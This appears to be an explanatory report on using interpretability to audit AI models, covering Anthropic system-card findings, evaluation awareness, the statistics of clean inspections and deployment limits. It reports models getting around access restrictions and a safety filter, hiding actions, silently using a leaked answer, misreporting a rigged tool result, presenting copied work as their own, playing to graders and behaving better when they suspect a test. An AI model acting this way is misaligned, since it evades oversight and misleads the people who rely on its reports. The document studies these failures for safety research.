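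The researchers ran thousands of such experiments and turned them into a prediction task. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The value of a tool was

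gain = AUC with the tool − AUC without it.

For Gemma, every gain was between −0.012 and +0.004, and none was distinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no gain on a second model, or with agents based on OpenAI's and Google's models instead of Anthropic's. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

The two tasks probably require different things, which is a better explanation than unfamiliarity with the tools, since three of the four authors had also worked on natural language autoencoders. A planted motive shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as reward-model bias in a recipe. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, and the hard part is telling whether it matters. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the suspected cause and the behaviour,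 but the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The agents could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against circuit tracing or steering. It is more worrying when nobody can run a clean experiment. A researcher can rename a parameter, but it is much harder to remove only a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether that suspicion was why it behaved well.

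### Diagnosing faults in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to investigate behaviour they had already noticed. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's internal activations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it. This suggested that the model had fixed on weak clues that the user was not a native English speaker.

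Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples. This is among the best-confirmed findings in the record, because this evidence does not depend on the autoencoder being accurate.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. A circuit-tracing analysis supported this account.

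Behavioural tests could have found both problems, and an automated behavioural audit did find the second. The internal tools added a likely cause, but finding it may not have required looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviours to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. For the rigged tool, both models named the published cause first every time. For the language switching, one model included the published cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. The models could not have memorised the answers, because their training data predated the paper. Internal evidence could still help a researcher choose between the guesses, but the results of Karvonen and colleagues' own prediction task suggest that current tools are weak at this.

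### Misconduct in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes problems that emerged mostly through use. An early version passed a 24-hour alignment review in February before the company gave staff wide access to it. Staff then encountered a few dozen significant incidents. In some, the model got around access restrictions to finish a task, and in a few rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. Its automated behavioural audits did not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened.

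Researchers afterwards analysed the model's internals to establish what it had represented as it acted. In the concealment cases, features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. The analysis also produced some evidence in the model's favour. In one episode, the model came across an answer it was not supposed to see and used it without saying so. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active only once the answer appeared.

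Other readings were harder to interpret. When a safety filter blocked one of the model's actions, the model tried a workaround while features for secrecy and policy violations were active. But the descriptions of its activations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's getting around a check but did not show that it regarded this as wrong.

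Experiments confirmed that an alarming feature does not necessarily indicate a bad intention. In one case where the model had searched for credentials it lacked, researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code. This made the model less likely to search for them, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Steering it towards calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, apparently because it deliberated less before acting. Both results would have been hard to predict from the features' labels.

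These interventions are stronger evidence than a label alone, but Anthropic ran them on its own model, and the outside alignment assessments it lists were behavioural. The analyses also used early versions of the model, which behaved worse than the released one.

Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times with these incidents in mind, and it saw no clear cover-ups in the final version. The internal tools are hard to credit with much of that improvement, because the researchers struggled to trace changes in behaviour during training to particular internal representations. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data turned up examples that had rewarded the behaviour directly. The internal findings did not determine the release decision either. Anthropic restricted access mainly because of the model's hacking abilities.

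### Watching the model during training

Internal tools have a clearer advantage when there is too much material for people to read. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and measured features for concepts such as deception and distress. It flagged transcripts with unusually high readings, used Claude to sort them, and had people review the most worrying groups.

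One flagged transcript exposed a bug in the training setup. The task required the model to delete files, but the environment did not provide the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Its solution was valid, so the result alone gave no reason to flag the transcript. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

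By the time it trained Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was running probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Fable 5, which has the same parameters but more safeguards, reports that when a probe flagged the model, an AI investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for mismatches between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. A probe for boredom flagged a case in which the model had copied from a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering. The copying had little to do with boredom, but the probe still led reviewers to it.

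The investigators also found that the model often seemed to know, without saying so, that a grader would score its work. Usually this looked like passive awareness, but sometimes the descriptions suggested the model was choosing its actions to please the grader. Separate probes gave higher readings on the same transcripts, which supports the finding, although sparse autoencoders did not detect it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases, so in this case the internal evidence revealed something mostly missing from the outputs.

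Anthropic suppressed the related activation patterns to test whether this awareness mattered. The model then made fewer showy statements about its own conduct and following instructions, and its reward fell. Suppression mostly affected presentation, and grader awareness was low in real internal coding sessions. Anthropic did not change training in direct response.

Anthropic sometimes fixed other training problems its monitoring uncovered. For both models, it avoided using the readings as a direct training signal, which Amodei advises against.

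### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Models often show internal signs of recognising a test without mentioning it, and this is the internal finding that matters most for safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random word-pieces from each response, used the autoencoder to describe the activations, and flagged the transcript if any description suggested awareness of a test. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

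| Model | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use | What the rate counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% in a test of destructive coding; 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Under 1% on claude.ai; 4% in internal coding sessions | Transcripts with at least one sign of awareness |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.6% in automated behavioural audits | About 0.3% in internal coding sessions | Single turns by the model |

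The two rows can't show whether awareness rose or fell between models, because one counts transcripts and the other counts turns. A single sign is enough to count a whole transcript, so transcript rates run higher. For Mythos Preview, about 29% of audit conversations contained unspoken awareness, but the rate per turn was 7.6% even with spoken awareness included. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Counting a transcript for any sign among 50 word-pieces also makes false alarms more likely. If the method gave a false alarm on one word-piece in a thousand, it would flag 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, of transcripts with no awareness.

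The gap between tests and ordinary use is more informative than either rate alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked it in other ways. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered it, as expected. The 4% in internal coding sessions came from two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations.

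The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model states it. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model stated this suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. The 50 word-pieces covered only a small part of each long response, but even descriptions taken right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three ways of measuring the model's awareness of being tested. It used probes, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, and the model's own estimate, given afterwards, of how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three showed high rates of awareness in the behavioural audits, but they agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed it. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probes gave readings similar to those from ordinary use, while the other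 two measures gave much higher readings. Anthropic could not tell whether the measures captured different kinds of awareness or were just noisy.

The third measure is behavioural, so detecting unspoken awareness does not strictly require internal access. But a model might realise it was in a test only after someone asked, and a deceptive model might lie. Internal measures are useful mainly because they are taken from the moment the model acted.

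Making tests more realistic may not stop models from suspecting they are being tested. All the measures rose with how suspicious a scenario looked, and some dangerous situations are inherently strange. If a model would also suspect a test in a real emergency, its suspicion during a simulated one distorts the result less. Anthropic had no comparable real emergencies to check this against.

To test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, Anthropic suppressed the related patterns in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misconduct in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but remained below the rate for Opus 4.6 without any suppression. For Mythos 5, only one of three patterns had a clear effect on both spoken awareness and misconduct, and suppressing some unrelated patterns changed misconduct by a similar amount. The tests probably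 make these models look somewhat better than they are, but the experiments do not establish by how much.

Anthropic released both models despite this awareness. It judged that 29% was low enough that, with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of Mythos Preview's behaviour. It was also fairly confident that it could detect major alignment problems in Mythos 5, partly because earlier models had behaved in real use much as its tests predicted, a track record that does not come from interpretability.

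### What other companies publish

OpenAI based its published case for releasing GPT-6 Astra on the model's behaviour, and Google DeepMind's account of monitoring Gemini 4 Argon concerned the model's written reasoning. Google has released sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models. Karvonen and colleagues used these autoencoders in their experiments, and Sheshadri and colleagues used one from Goodfire.

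Anthropic has published code and natural language autoencoders for several open models, and Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models. Outsiders can use these releases to repeat the studies and dispute their conclusions. They can't repeat the studies in Anthropic's system cards without access to Claude's activations. The results that outsiders can check most thoroughly therefore come from models less capable than the ones being considered for release.

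### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Judging this requires knowing the tools' sensitivity, or the share of real defects they detect. Planted flaws allow a rough estimate because the researchers know what is there to find. A success rate of 12% to 15% on one hidden motive is far from reliable, and the best result across the 56 models came from a method that doesn't read activations.

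Repeated attempts would help only up to a point. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 96% of the time. But the developer would also have around 17 wrong reports and need a way to recognise the right ones. Attempts by the same agent with the same tools are also likely to fail for the same reasons.

Nobody knows how many defects the inspections of released models missed, so a list of successful diagnoses cannot provide a detection rate. Anthropic has clearly widened its coverage, from studying selected transcripts to running probes on nearly everything a model does in post-training. But wider coverage does not help with problems that the probes cannot detect. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether current mechanistic methods were suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural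 methods handle poorly.

As of December 2026, the published evidence does not show that Anthropic has met its goal. A convincing demonstration would include how often auditors find flaws, and how often they raise false alarms, across a varied set of models when they do not know which ones are flawed.

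## What a clean inspection does and does not prove

Those two rates, for flaws found and false alarms, also determine how much an inspection that finds nothing should reassure people. Finding a defect is much easier than showing that there is none. A surveyor who opens one wall and finds dry rot knows that the house has it, but if ten walls are sound, there may still be rot behind the eleventh. Likewise, researchers who find a hidden motive in a model, and confirm it by altering the activations, have good evidence that the motive exists. If they find nothing, the strength of the evidence that there is no hidden motive depends on how likely they were to detect one.

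### How much a clean result lowers the risk

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks a new model has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden defect. The developer's inspection has a sensitivity of 70% and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Among 10,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective models | 350 | 150 | 500 |
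| Sound models | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

Of the 8,700 models with a clean result, 150 are defective, or about 1.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. If *p* is the chance of a defect before the inspection, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

P(defect | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

= 0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.017.

A clean result cuts the risk by about two thirds, which makes the inspection well worth doing, but the remaining 1.7% is still high if the defect could cause a catastrophe. Lowering the risk to 0.1% would require a sensitivity of about 98%, which means missing only eight or nine of the 500 defective models. Eliminating false alarms would lower it only to 1.6%.

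An alarm does not prove that a model is defective either, since only 350 of the 1,300 alarms, or 27%, come from defective models. But unlike a clean result, an alarm gives researchers something specific to investigate, and they can often confirm or dismiss it with further experiments.

The answer also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first estimated a 30% chance of a defect would lower it to 12.5% after the same clean result, while someone who started at 1% would lower it to 0.3%. Two people who agree about the inspection can therefore disagree about whether to trust the model.

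### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

Researchers mostly measure sensitivity on defects they planted themselves, and the results depend heavily on how they planted them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to detect when models had learned them from invented documents than from demonstrations, and harder to detect when models had been better trained not to confess them. So no single sensitivity figure for a tool holds for every defect.

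Nobody knows which planted defects, if any, resemble the ones that arise by accident. Accidental defects might be easier to find because nobody trained the model to conceal them, or harder because they could develop gradually over a long training run instead of in one short, separate stage. Auditors who used a natural language autoencoder to look for one planted motive succeeded at best about 15% of the time. If the sensitivity were that low, a clean result would lower the risk from 5% to only 4.7%.

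A sensitivity of 98% would be hard to demonstrate, even on planted defects. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, a tool would have to catch around 175 independent planted defects without a miss to show that it is good enough to bring the risk down to 0.1%. Catching the defect in all 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues would show only that the tool's miss rate is below about 5%. It would show even less in practice, because those models share just 14 behaviours and so are not independent tests.

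Overestimating a tool's sensitivity can lead a team to badly underestimate the risk that remains after a clean result. A team that believes its tool detects 98% of defects will put that risk at about 0.1%. If the tool really detects 30%, the risk is 3.9%, more than thirty times as high. Barez and colleagues think this kind of false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability.

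Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, also warn that fragile methods create a false sense of security. They propose grading methods on five tiers of evidence, the highest of which requires a method's findings to lead to real-world experiments that confirm them. They observe that researchers often validate a method on a handful of examples, and they want tests on dozens of varied tasks instead. They also want a method to succeed where the truth is known before anyone relies on it where the truth is unknown. This is a sensible standard, but the known cases of hidden defects are mostly ones that were planted, so doubt would remain about accidental defects.

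### How an inspection can miss a defect

The simplest reason is that an inspection may cover only part of the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining only 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If a defect is equally likely to be anywhere, even a tool that detects every defect in the part it examines would have a sensitivity of 30%, so a clean result could leave the 3.9% risk above.

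Researchers look first where trouble seems likely. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. Starting with those features is sensible, but features with innocent labels can also contribute to deception, and this search would miss them. The percentage covered is also hard to calculate for a real model. Any readable account of a network leaves something out, and researchers cannot easily tell how much the missing part matters because they do not understand it.

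With many tools, including sparse autoencoders and transcoders, researchers also study a readable stand-in for the model, which may get the same results by a different method. For example, two programs can both add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one by adding them one at a time and the other by calculating *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Someone who studied only the second program would not learn how the first one works. If the first also contained a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer when *n* is 7,301, a copy built from examples that left out that number would not include the instruction.

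Researchers can check a stand-in against the original model, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. But they can check only the mechanisms they have found in the stand-in. If the stand-in lacks a deception circuit that the original has, they have nothing to test. Barez and colleagues conclude that a clean search shows only that nobody found the mechanism in the stand-in, which they consider far from a useful guarantee.

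A convincing label can be misleading too. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that activates on false statements, labels it "lying", and sees that it stays inactive throughout a safety test. This is reassuring only if the model uses that feature when it lies. The feature might instead respond to fiction, or to errors the model notices in other people's writing. Intervening on the feature can show whether it affects the model's output. Sanchez and Yu also recommend checking whether reviewers are too easily persuaded. In a study of genes linked to heart disease, researchers mixed the interactions an algorithm had picked out with random and middle-ranked ones, and biologists reviewed them without knowing which were which. Auditors could do the same with features. If reviewers find a random set of features just as meaningful, the reviewers' labels deserve little weight.

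Backup pathways can also defeat an intervention. If either of two circuits is enough to produce a behaviour, disabling one at a time leaves the behaviour unchanged, and researchers may wrongly conclude that neither circuit matters. Barez and colleagues describe a report that declares a deception circuit completely removed, although a backup pathway has since emerged. A network that compensates for a part researchers have disabled is said to self-repair. One reader, commenting on Leo Gao's case for full understanding, *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, cited self-repair as a reason to be less optimistic about getting robust answers in practice.

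The conditions of use may also differ from those of the inspection. Adding a pattern to the activations may reduce abusive language on a standard test but fail with new slang or in another language. Features can become unreliable in the same way. Barez and colleagues stress that these failures are silent. A steering method that stops working raises no error, and a monitor that no longer recognises a dangerous pattern gives the same output as it would if the pattern were absent. They advise developers to keep measuring the tools' performance in real use, and to make the system switch to more conservative responses when a safeguard fails.

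Barez and colleagues also warn that sufficiently capable models may come to resist inspection.

### Successive explanations of one small network

Even without these complications, a careful explanation can be incomplete. The best example comes from networks that learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Researchers train a network with one hidden layer to name the result of combining two rearrangements, *a* and *b*. They know the right answer for all 14,400 pairs, and the group theory behind the problem is thoroughly understood.

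Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer *c*:

score(c) = trace[ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹)].

Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When *c* is the right answer, undoing it returns every card to its place, so the trace is as large as possible.

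The evidence looked strong. Scores calculated this way from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing the remaining variation did not make the network worse. Chughtai and colleagues also found the matrices in the network's weights and the products of those matrices in its activations. Deleting the parts they had identified as important destroyed the network's performance, while deleting the parts they had identified as noise did no harm. They wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits such networks learn.

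Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that the network's neurons sorted the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put a particular card in a particular position. Each neuron helped to rule out one such set, and together the neurons left only the right answer. Apart from one trivial case, the researchers found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices.

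Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted this account equally well. Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering 128 trained networks. For example, they replaced the rule that turns negative results into zero with one that makes them positive. If their account was right, this change would help the neurons work better, and the networks' errors did shrink. They too described their reverse engineering as complete, though they cautioned that more than one theory can fit the same observations.

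The next year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller account that included both sets of observations, and a stricter test. If people really understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Wu and colleagues used each explanation to construct an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation says. For each pair of rearrangements, they then checked whether

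idealised network's margin for the right answer > largest possible difference from the real network.

Wu and colleagues tested whether an explanation of how a network works could guarantee that the network gives the right answers. They trained 100 networks, all of which were right on every pair of inputs. The coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and many of these turned out to work differently from the explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore claimed to understand only "roughly half" of the networks they examined.

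A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the proof may be too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network that could not have worked as the coset explanation described, and the effects were in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass an intervention test and still be wrong, even though interventions are among the best evidence researchers have about language models.

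*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that training drives each neuron in these networks to specialise in a single irreducible representation, one of the basic sets of matrices from the 2023 account. The proof covers every finite group, but only for networks that square their neurons' inputs, which makes the mathematics easier.

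The networks answered every question correctly, so none of these revisions changed what anyone should expect them to do. An incomplete explanation can be good enough to predict ordinary behaviour. But an auditor who used either of the 2023 accounts to declare that a network contained no other mechanism would have been wrong, even though the network was tiny, the list of inputs was complete and the task was well understood. An auditor of a leading language model has none of those advantages.

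### Whether any method can be highly reliable

Because of difficulties like these, Nanda concluded in 2025 that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor behavioural methods offer a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome as a rough standard for high reliability. To show that an inspection is that sensitive, researchers would have to plant about 3,000 defects and find every one, and they have no superintelligent models in which to plant them.

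Nanda suspected that models combine some clean, readable structure with many special cases and half-learned rules. He guessed that important abilities such as deception would be in the clean part, but he was not sure. He also did not know whether people would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule deception out. He doubted that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He acknowledged that this was a forecast about future research and that he was not especially confident in it.

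One response is to aim for a much deeper understanding. Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. He cites a circuit published in 2022 that used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team now trains networks to have sparse connections and can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these are new networks built to be readable. Gao also concedes that every existing interpretability technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

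AI systems that do research might also improve the tools faster than people could. Nanda took this possibility seriously, and said he could not reason well about what the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work might achieve. AI could, for example, examine each of the millions of features in a dictionary. But people would have to trust the AI systems doing this, and Nanda regarded those systems' work as another source of error. This reply is strongest if moderately capable systems, which people can check more easily, develop the methods before anyone needs them for superintelligence.

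### Combining checks that fail differently

Nanda still thought interpretability was worth including among several imperfect safeguards. How much it adds to a behavioural test depends on the overlap between their errors:

chance that both miss = chance that the inspection misses × chance that the test misses what the inspection missed.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a behavioural test that also has a sensitivity of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The inspection missed 150 of the 500 defective models. If the two checks' errors are independent, the test catches 70% of those 150 and misses 45. The overlap could also be larger:

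| Errors of the two checks | Defective models that pass both | Sound models that pass both | Risk after two clean results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 45 | 7,695 | 0.6% |
| The test catches only a third of the defects that the inspection missed | 100 | 7,695 | 1.3% |
| Identical | 150 | 8,550 | 1.7% |

Four independent checks of this quality would bring the risk below 0.1%, and none of them would need to reach 98% sensitivity. However, about a third of sound models would fail at least one check, so the developer would need a good way to investigate alarms.

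It is hard to make checks fully independent. A sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder may read the same activations, and the same AI agent may interpret both. Inspections and behavioural tests are less alike, but they can still fail together. If a hidden trigger never comes up during testing, the model will behave well and its activations may also contain nothing suspicious. Researchers can measure how often checks fail together by counting how many planted defects one check catches after another has missed them, though accidental defects might not give the same result.

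### How to word a clean result

A search can fail for many reasons, so a report should say what the search covered. Barez and colleagues would have researchers report that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. These scores estimate how much each connection contributed to the output. They also want reports to name the tools used and state their limitations.

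*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) sets out broader conditions for relying on systems that nobody fully understands. People should state the scope of what they know and the assumptions behind it, let others inspect the evidence, and disclose what remains unknown. Someone must be responsible for the judgment, and people must be able to act on it and keep it up to date as the system changes. Dykstra was writing about the security of AI agents, but the same conditions apply to an inspection report.

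A report should also give the numbers behind any sensitivity it claims. If a tool found 70 of 100 planted defects, its true sensitivity for defects of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 79%. With the other figures from the earlier example, the risk after a clean result would then be between 1.2% and 2.3%. An honest report of an invented inspection might read:

> The team examined the 1,000 features most closely associated with deception, at one layer of the released model, in 20,000 transcripts of coding work. It altered each feature in turn and found none that caused deceptive behaviour. In trials on other models, the same method found 70 of 100 planted defects and raised false alarms on 10 of 100 sound models. The team did not examine other layers, features or kinds of work, and it does not know how well the method detects defects that nobody planted. These findings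 do not apply to later versions of the model.

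## Whether understanding and deployment limits replace or strengthen each other

A developer that receives a report like this could loosen the model's deployment limits because the result was clean, or keep them in case the inspection missed something. The right choice depends on how inspections and limits affect each other's value.

Inspections and deployment limits are substitutes in some ways and complements in others. Two measures are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as an umbrella is less useful to someone with a good raincoat. They are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as a smoke alarm is more useful in a building with a fire escape.

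### How each can replace the other

The harm to expect from releasing a model is

expected harm = chance of a defect × exposure × damage.

Damage is the harm a defective model would do if anyone could use it for anything. Exposure is the share of that damage possible under the actual conditions of use, so it is 1 for an unrestricted release and 0 for a model nobody runs.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden defect, and that the defect would cause $1 billion in damage in an unrestricted release. The expected harm of that release is $50 million, and a limit that cuts exposure by 90% reduces it by $45 million. The inspection in that example detected 70% of defects and raised false alarms on 10% of sound models, so a clean result lowered the chance of a defect to about 1.7%. That lowers the expected harm of an unrestricted release to about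 $17 million, so the same limit reduces it by only about $15.5 million. The limit also makes the inspection less valuable, because a clean result lowers expected harm by about $33 million without the limit but by only $3.3 million with it.

In principle, understanding could make limits unnecessary. If researchers could show that a model had no chance of containing a defect, a limit that guarded only against that defect would prevent no harm, and even a small drawback would be a reason to remove it. In practice, neither measure reduces its part of the formula to zero, so each leaves some risk that the other can reduce.

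### Why an inspection needs the power to withhold

The formula leaves out what the developer does with the result. Suppose releasing the model yields a benefit of 20, whether or not it is defective. An unrestricted release then loses 30 on average (20 − 50), so a developer with no further information should withhold the model, which yields 0.

Now add the inspection. Of all models like this one, 87% get a clean result, including the 1.5% that are defective but pass anyway. If the developer releases the model only after a clean result, the average outcome is

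0.87 × 20 − 0.015 × 1,000 = 17.4 − 15 = 2.4.

A developer that releases the model whatever the inspection finds still loses 30, because the result doesn't change what the developer does. The inspection is therefore worth 2.4 to a developer that can withhold the model and nothing to one that can't. It also raises the value of being able to withhold the model from 30 to 32.4, because the developer can now release 90% of sound models and still hold back 70% of defective ones.

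After an alarm, a developer might withhold a model only temporarily, while it retrains the model and inspects it again. But this still delays the release, and a company that has promised investors a launch date, or fears a rival will launch first, may be unable to act on what its inspectors find, even if they are excellent.

The gain of 2.4 also depends on a fairly sensitive inspection. If sensitivity fell below about 65%, releasing the model without restrictions after a clean result would be worse than withholding it. Auditors who used a natural language autoencoder to look for a planted motive succeeded at best 15% of the time, and at that sensitivity the developer would lose about 25 on average.

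### When a limit is worth its cost

Developers usually have options between full release and no release. Suppose a limit cuts exposure by 90% but also reduces the benefit by 40%, perhaps because it keeps out some honest customers. A limited release then gains 12 − 5 = 7 on average, even without an inspection. A limit that halved both the benefit and the exposure would lose 15, which is better than an unrestricted release but worse than withholding the model. So a limited release is worthwhile when the limit cuts harmful uses much more than valuable ones.

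| Policy | Average outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted release | −30 |
| No release | 0 |
| Unrestricted release, but only after a clean result | 2.4 |
| Limited release without an inspection | 7 |
| Limited release, but only after a clean result | 8.9 |

The best policy here uses both measures. The developer should lift the limit only when

chance of a defect < benefit lost to the limit / damage the limit prevents.

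In the example, the limit costs 8 and prevents 900 of the 1,000 in damage, so it is worth keeping if the chance of a defect is above 8/900, or about 0.9%. One clean result leaves a 1.7% chance, so the limit should stay. Two clean results from checks with unrelated errors would lower the chance to 0.6%, and the developer could lift the limit. If the second check caught only a third of the defects that the first had missed, the chance would be 1.3% and the limit should stay.

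No single level of understanding is therefore enough to justify removing limits in general. A limit that has almost no drawbacks, such as denying a spreadsheet assistant access to the company's payroll system, should stay even after researchers find a lot of reassuring evidence about the model. Limits should be removed much sooner if they have serious drawbacks and prevent little damage.

### What understanding could remove from each kind of risk

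In the example so far, the danger comes from a defect in the model, but some risks have other sources.

Understanding comes closest to replacing limits when the risk is that the model will make a mistake. If researchers find and correct a bad rule in the model, nobody needs a limit to guard against it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then reverses its advice when the patient says it was probably just stress. Researchers could steer the model's activations to make it keep to its original advice, but such corrections often work less well on related tasks. A hospital would still be wise to limit the chatbot to the kinds of questions on which the correction had been tested.

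With misalignment, a model has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses these separately:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Inspection mainly provides evidence about whether a model would attempt something harmful. Limits and monitoring mainly reduce the chance that it would succeed. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was better at getting around restrictions and people gave it more autonomy. If, for example, a new model makes half as many attempts as the old one but each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half. Better alignment therefore doesn't justify relaxing limits if the model's abilities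 are growing faster.

The two chances can also affect each other. A misaligned model might behave well only because it expects to get caught. Anthropic considered whether such a model might hold back for months, even after public release, but thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. If a model did this, its good record under tight limits would be poor evidence of how it would act without them. Inspection would be especially useful here because it might reveal an aim the model had never acted on.

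When people misuse a model, there may be no defect in it to find, because explaining a software flaw to an attacker is the same behavior as explaining it to an engineer who wants to fix it. Understanding the model could still help developers build better limits against misuse. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that uses sparse autoencoder features to find the parameters associated with a concept and then edits those parameters to remove the concept. It reduced models' accuracy on the chosen concepts to near chance while largely preserving their other abilities. Removal could be valuable for knowledge with few good uses, such as how to make a particular toxin, but it is much less attractive for hacking skills, because defenders would lose them too. The method can also leave some of the knowledge accessible through certain prompts.

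Understanding can even weaken a limit. If researchers publish the mechanism a model uses to refuse dangerous requests, someone with access to the model might work out how to phrase a request that doesn't activate it. Barez and colleagues don't think this justifies restricting interpretability research, since openness also lets outsiders find faults, but they advise researchers to warn developers before publishing the details of a weakness.

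Society-wide effects can arise even when a model is sound and all its users are honest. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 had taken one day to make a change across Stripe's code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Any concern about what this will do to programmers' jobs would be just as warranted if people could read the model's every step. Governments and companies can influence such effects by preparing for them and by adjusting the pace and scale of deployment, but inspecting the model would hardly help.

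### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

These risks can differ greatly within a single model. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures", but decided in April 2026 not to release it generally, largely because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's safety policy had not required that decision.

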